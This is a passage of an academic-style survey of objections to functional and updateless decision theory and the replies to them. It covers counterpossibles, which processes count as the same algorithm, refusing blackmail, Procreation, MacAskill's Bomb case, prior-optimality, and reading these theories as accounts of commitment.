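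Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar complaint about EDT using a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee a red light in any later round, and his captors then erase his memory. If he is disposed to pay, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, so under common assumptions about how to reason after memory loss, an agent following EDT would pay. Before he sees a light, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, so an evidential agent who didn't update on the light would keep the dollar.

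Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) also relies on an earlier standpoint. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made predictions about her. In Newcomb's problem, she would have wanted to bind herself to take one box, so she takes one box. This reasoning does not require her to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output.

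In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An FDT agent cooperates because her twin is running the same function. Judging plans from the start of her life is not enough by itself to make an agent cooperate. If she values plans only by their causal effects, she still defects, because binding herself to cooperate would not have bound her twin.

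### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If a function outputs "one-box" on some input, it is logically necessary that it does. Asking what would happen if it output "two-box" therefore means supposing something logically impossible, called a *counterpossible*. Schwarz has three worries about this.

When mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT in fact outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" implies both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. A second worry is that the agent's probabilities might not stay coherent, since the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's about expected utility covers FDT, but the theorem assumes coherence. A third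 worry is that if FDT gave a different answer to one problem, its answers to other problems might change too. The agent might then choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account, but they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though supposing it false may well be contradictory. An FDT agent needs this skill only to work out how other people's predictions would change. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a deterministic CDT agent also imagines acts other than the only one it can take. The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent doesn't know her own output, and less well once she is nearly certain that she will take one box but still has to suppose that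 she won't.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is possible. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, develops this thought. "The function I use to decide" can name one particular function, whose outputs are fixed. It can also be a description that picks out different functions in different possible situations, as "the mayor" can pick out different people. On the second reading, "the function I use outputs 'two-box'" is contingent, and Kocurek argues that this reading yields FDT's usual verdicts. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs and keeps that certainty throughout. Few people are in that position, though an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

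Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different function. They objected that the predictor models her *actual* function, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Kocurek's reading seems to avoid this problem, because a predictor who models whatever function she has would have modeled the new one. The reading is harder to apply to a distant twin, because supposing that she runs a different function doesn't obviously change what her twin runs.

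For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek thinks the coherence problem has a solution. The theorist can state the laws of probability in classical logic while describing an agent who temporarily reasons with different meanings for "not" and "and". To judge a counterpossible, the agent considers reinterpretations that would make the supposition true. But only some reinterpretations are reasonable, depending on the context, and Kocurek concedes that the problem remains to that extent.

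### Which processes run the same algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is any fact about which processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the two machines run different algorithms, but if it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and a choice of how to interpret them. If the same is true of the agent and a simulation of her, FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on the interpretation. On most theories of physical computation, one process can also run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine that part of the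 economy changing with her choice.

MacAskill adds that predictors seldom need a copy of anyone's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor relies on nationality. FDT would presumably treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Soares and Levinstein accept this result in a similar case, where the predictor uses only eye color. That seems reasonable, since a blue-eyed person couldn't have filled the box by deciding differently. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes the prediction. A predictor who uses the agent's past choices is a more awkward case for FDT, because those choices came from something like her present procedure, and nobody has a theory of how similar two procedures have to be for FDT to treat them as the same.

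He also objects that the line between correlation and prediction is arbitrary. Suppose that a physical process makes people one-box and also puts the money in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an onlooker sees that the process will make someone one-box, and so puts the money in the box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. Its advice therefore has to switch from two boxes to one at some point between an onlooker who is poor at predicting and a competent predictor.

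Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's post, says that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate and recommends looking at UDT instead. He says that for a single agent working through a tree of possible events and choices, ranking policies by the prior is well defined "without broaching the topic of logical counterfactuals". He thinks the indeterminacy is a problem for FDT's rivals too. For example, an EDT agent that is a computer program runs into trouble if it can prove too much about its own actions.

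Demski concedes that this clear case leaves out problems with several players and uncertainty about logical facts, so the general problem of logical counterfactuals remains unsolved. Even the single-agent tree relies partly on stipulation, because anyone who draws it for Newcomb's problem has already assumed that the prediction follows the agent's policy. MacAskill says that whether it does may have no definite answer.

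## Objections to acting on the prior, and the replies

MacAskill and Schwarz both direct their criticism at FDT. Their doubts about counterpossibles, and about which processes run the same algorithm, concern FDT's way of working out what depends on a choice, so a theory with a different method might escape them. Their other objections concern an agent who knows exactly what situation she is in and still accepts a loss, because her policy looked best by the prior. A UDT agent does this too, so these objections apply to UDT as much as to FDT. (What a TDT agent would do depends on whether she holds her observation fixed after the surgery, as with the transparent boxes.)

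### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

FDT's defenders accept much of the behavior that critics find absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received a letter saying that the program is running.

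CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get such letters. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and one of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is cheaper whenever e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900. Their agent refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose a million dollars. (They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but they presumably meant 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 at the lower rate.) They admit that "these are odd conclusions".

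In Schwarz's version of the blackmail problem, the agent has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. She is certain she will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. A person who refuses may well be someone who probably would not have been blackmailed, but he can't see how that is relevant now, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

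Because the blackmailer demands only $1, FDT recommends refusing only if she is very reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. Heighn defends refusing on these terms in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. If the blackmailer errs once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) cases, an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. Heighn adds that the decision first takes place in the blackmailer's brain, when she predicts it.

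Another defender goes further and holds that the person reading the letter may be merely hypothetical, and that her choice determines whether she is real. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thinks he can see what the defender means, but finds no argument that it bears on rational choice. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 case from neutral premises.

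### What "doing better" measures

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how the agents are compared. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both receive the blackmailer's letter, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. If both see a full box B, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets letters or sees full boxes.

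Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should take this into account. But he prefers to judge which choices are rational by comparing results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment, since somebody might punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. They can't yet define fairness formally. Suppose someone copies an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The original agent always loses, even though the punisher looks only at acts. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends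 partly on what is already in the box.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to a critic of FDT, defends the appeal to fair problems by pointing out that, for any decision theory, someone can construct a scenario in which people suffer just for following it. This is a good answer to such scenarios when they are used against FDT, but it doesn't settle whether Newcomb's problem is fair.

Schwarz's Procreation case involves no such punisher. An agent knows that having a child would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having the child. A CDT agent with the same father takes her own existence for granted, stays childless and has a much better life. The case challenges both subjunctive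 dependence and updatelessness, because the FDT agent treats her father's choice as varying with her own and sets aside the evidence that she exists.

Heighn's *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* calls some of Schwarz's criticisms unfair. In Procreation, the two agents differ in more than their theories, since only the FDT agent has a father who reasons as she does. If each had a father who followed her own theory, the CDT agent's father would have stayed childless and she would probably never have been born. The FDT agent would then do better by the story's values. But this changes Schwarz's case, in which the FDT agent gives up a good life for the sake of an existence that she already has and that her choice can't take away.

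Schwarz has another explanation of why refusing blackmail can seem sensible. Suppose the agent is proud and would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Under CDT she should then refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Similarly, someone who cares as much about her twin's payoff as her own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Evolution could have favored such feelings without favoring FDT. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. She would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This may well explain why people refuse to pay blackmailers, but it doesn't help an agent who cares only about her own money, which is the agent the theories disagree about.

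### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation indicated that she would take Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

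MacAskill says that CDT and EDT recommend Right and FDT recommends Left. His argument has this structure:

1. The agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each box would bring her.
2. An agent who is certain of these things should take the act that pays most. MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
3. So she should take Right.
4. FDT tells her to take Left.
5. So FDT is wrong.

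MacAskill anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that an agent is certain of her evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. Most of the dispute is about whether FDT recommends Left and whether Guaranteed Payoffs is true.

FDT's recommendation depends on how bad burning is, which can be expressed as a loss of B dollars. If the agent's policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she will find one there only once in 10²⁴ cases, at an average cost of B/10²⁴ dollars. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will nearly always see one and pay $100. Judged by the prior, Left is better unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶. People accept a far larger risk of a horrible death when they drive across town to save $100.

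*Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory*, a post from July 2026, argues that stakes this lopsided tempt people to play safe out of fear. One commenter on MacAskill's post suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better choice under the prior if the predictor errs less than about 9% of the time. An agent who sees the fine in Left and chooses Left anyway no longer looks insane, so the horror of Bomb probably comes partly from the burning. But she still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

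Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notices that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. The answer changes UDT's advice:

- **She sees no bomb.** She naturally takes Left, so the predictor leaves the bomb out unless she makes a mistake. An agent who does see a bomb knows that this mistake has happened, and it would have happened whatever she was disposed to do on seeing one. UDT tells her to take Right.
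- **She sees a bomb.** The prediction then depends on what the agent does when she sees a bomb, so the calculation above applies and UDT tells her to take Left.

MacAskill needs the version in which the simulated agent sees a bomb. The same commenter thinks this version does succeed against UDT, at least for human beings. An agent who sees the bomb can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she ceases to exist as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left burns her. She should therefore take Right.

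UDT can't give her this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". In effect, it makes an agent altruistic toward her copies. The commenter thinks humans plausibly have selfish values of this kind, but sees little sense in giving them to an AI.

Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that she had not done so. If she then took Right, the commenter didn't know how to argue that she was wrong, except by showing that such selfishness is a mistake. This objection is harder for UDT's defenders to dismiss than MacAskill's, because it doesn't assume Guaranteed Payoffs.

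### Judging by the prior

Abram Demski, in his comments on MacAskill's post, rejects Guaranteed Payoffs as MacAskill applies it. His standard is prior-optimality, which ranks policies by expected utility under the prior that defines the decision problem. In Bomb, an agent whose policy is to take Left is betting on saving $100, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor. Demski says that if she sees the bomb and complains, she is like a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then decides that the bet was irrational.

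The agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100, so she is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet handed over the money. A gambler who has already put down her stake has nothing left to decide once the dice fall, so the comparison with her isn't quite right.

A commenter who works at MIRI describes a bet like that. A predictor offers the agent $2 against her $1 on a fair coin. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar if she loses. But people who would keep it never collect when they win, so the bet is worth nothing to them, while people who would pay make 50 cents on average. The commenter objects that the principle prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across the two outcomes of the coin, as it also does in counterfactual mugging. Other commenters point out that someone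 who follows it can't make a credible promise to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

Demski also argues that a decision problem should include a definite account of how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The construction of Bomb includes the predictor and her error rate, and these supply the prior. If the problem is only that Left burns the agent and Right costs $100, with no predictor, an FDT agent takes Right, as CDT and EDT agents do with or without the predictor. Demski grants that UDT in a sense "changes the problem", because MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. A construction is easy to specify in a thought experiment, but outside one an agent would have to work out for herself which earlier standpoint supplies the prior.

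MacAskill thinks that prior-optimality leads to absurd choices even in everyday cases. Suppose an agent's prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by her prior, but that she should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replies that the prior ranks policies, and one policy is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Suppose she began 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and that eating the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and eating the other 0. Under the prior, "always avocado" is then worth 0.7, "always hummus" 0.3, and "whichever I like after tasting" 1. So she takes the hummus. Like the commuter with her umbrella, she does what she would have done by updating. This seems to answer the objection completely.

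### Acts, dispositions and commitments

MacAskill believes that a causal decision theorist can keep what is attractive about FDT. In what he calls global CDT, the theorist separately assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected utility. On this view, paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who refuses, provided that others can tell what sort of person someone is. Such a person acts irrationally when she refuses, but it was rational for her to have the disposition that leads her to do so.

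MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate these assessments when they ask which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. He takes that question to be about the best procedure for her to use, which depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to adopt any other theory.

Demski replies that a global theorist can also assess the output of an algorithm on a given input. In Bomb, the best output is "Left", because setting it affects the simulation as well as the agent. Global CDT therefore favors Left as an output but Right as an act, and the agent can take only one box. Demski wants the best procedure to lead to the best policy, and that policy to the best act. He adds that CDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep theirs. MacAskill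 can accept this, since he thinks a theory of which acts are rational need not be the theory that benefits the agents who follow it.

The argument has continued with little change. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* appeared in August 2025. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived MacAskill's case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that the bomb's rarity is irrelevant to someone who is looking at it.

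In another of the essay's examples, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Under FDT, an agent who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn considers a similar case, in which a predictor decides whether to create the agent. Heighn answers that the agent's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, and that if it decides there to keep her legs, the predictor won't create her. Heighn's opponent objects that decision theories aren't about what kind of agent one wants to be, but Heighn says they are.

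*Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory* recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can then pay $100 or refuse and suffer a large loss. The extortionist also loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked, but if he misjudges it and attacks, it suffers the large loss. Critics of FDT judge the company by what it does once attacked, and defenders judge it by its policy. The post's author doubts that the word "rational" settles which of them is correct, and considers this an instance of an old dispute in game theory about whether to honor a commitment once breaking it would be better.

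This suggests reading UDT and FDT as accounts of commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act". On this reading, an agent resolves early in life to follow a rule like Meacham's, doing whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Even a CDT agent has reason to resolve this before she meets a blackmailer or gets lost in the desert. If she later takes Left in Bomb, she is keeping her resolution, and she needn't believe that she can change what is in the box.

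The commitment reading makes her choice easier to understand but doesn't fully justify it. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has reason to commit herself only before the prediction, and the predictor in Bomb may have died before the agent made any resolution. Also, if the resolution binds her, she has no choice left to assess, and if it doesn't, she still has to decide whether to keep it with the bomb in front of her.

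Her values may give her a reason to keep it. In a comment on *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, Dai says that his first post on UDT was explicit about its metaphysical assumptions. The agent in that post cares about what happens in many possible worlds. If the agent in Bomb does too, the $100 she saves in all the worlds where the predictor was right still counts for her after she has seen the bomb. That money doesn't count for her if she cares only about the world she is in.
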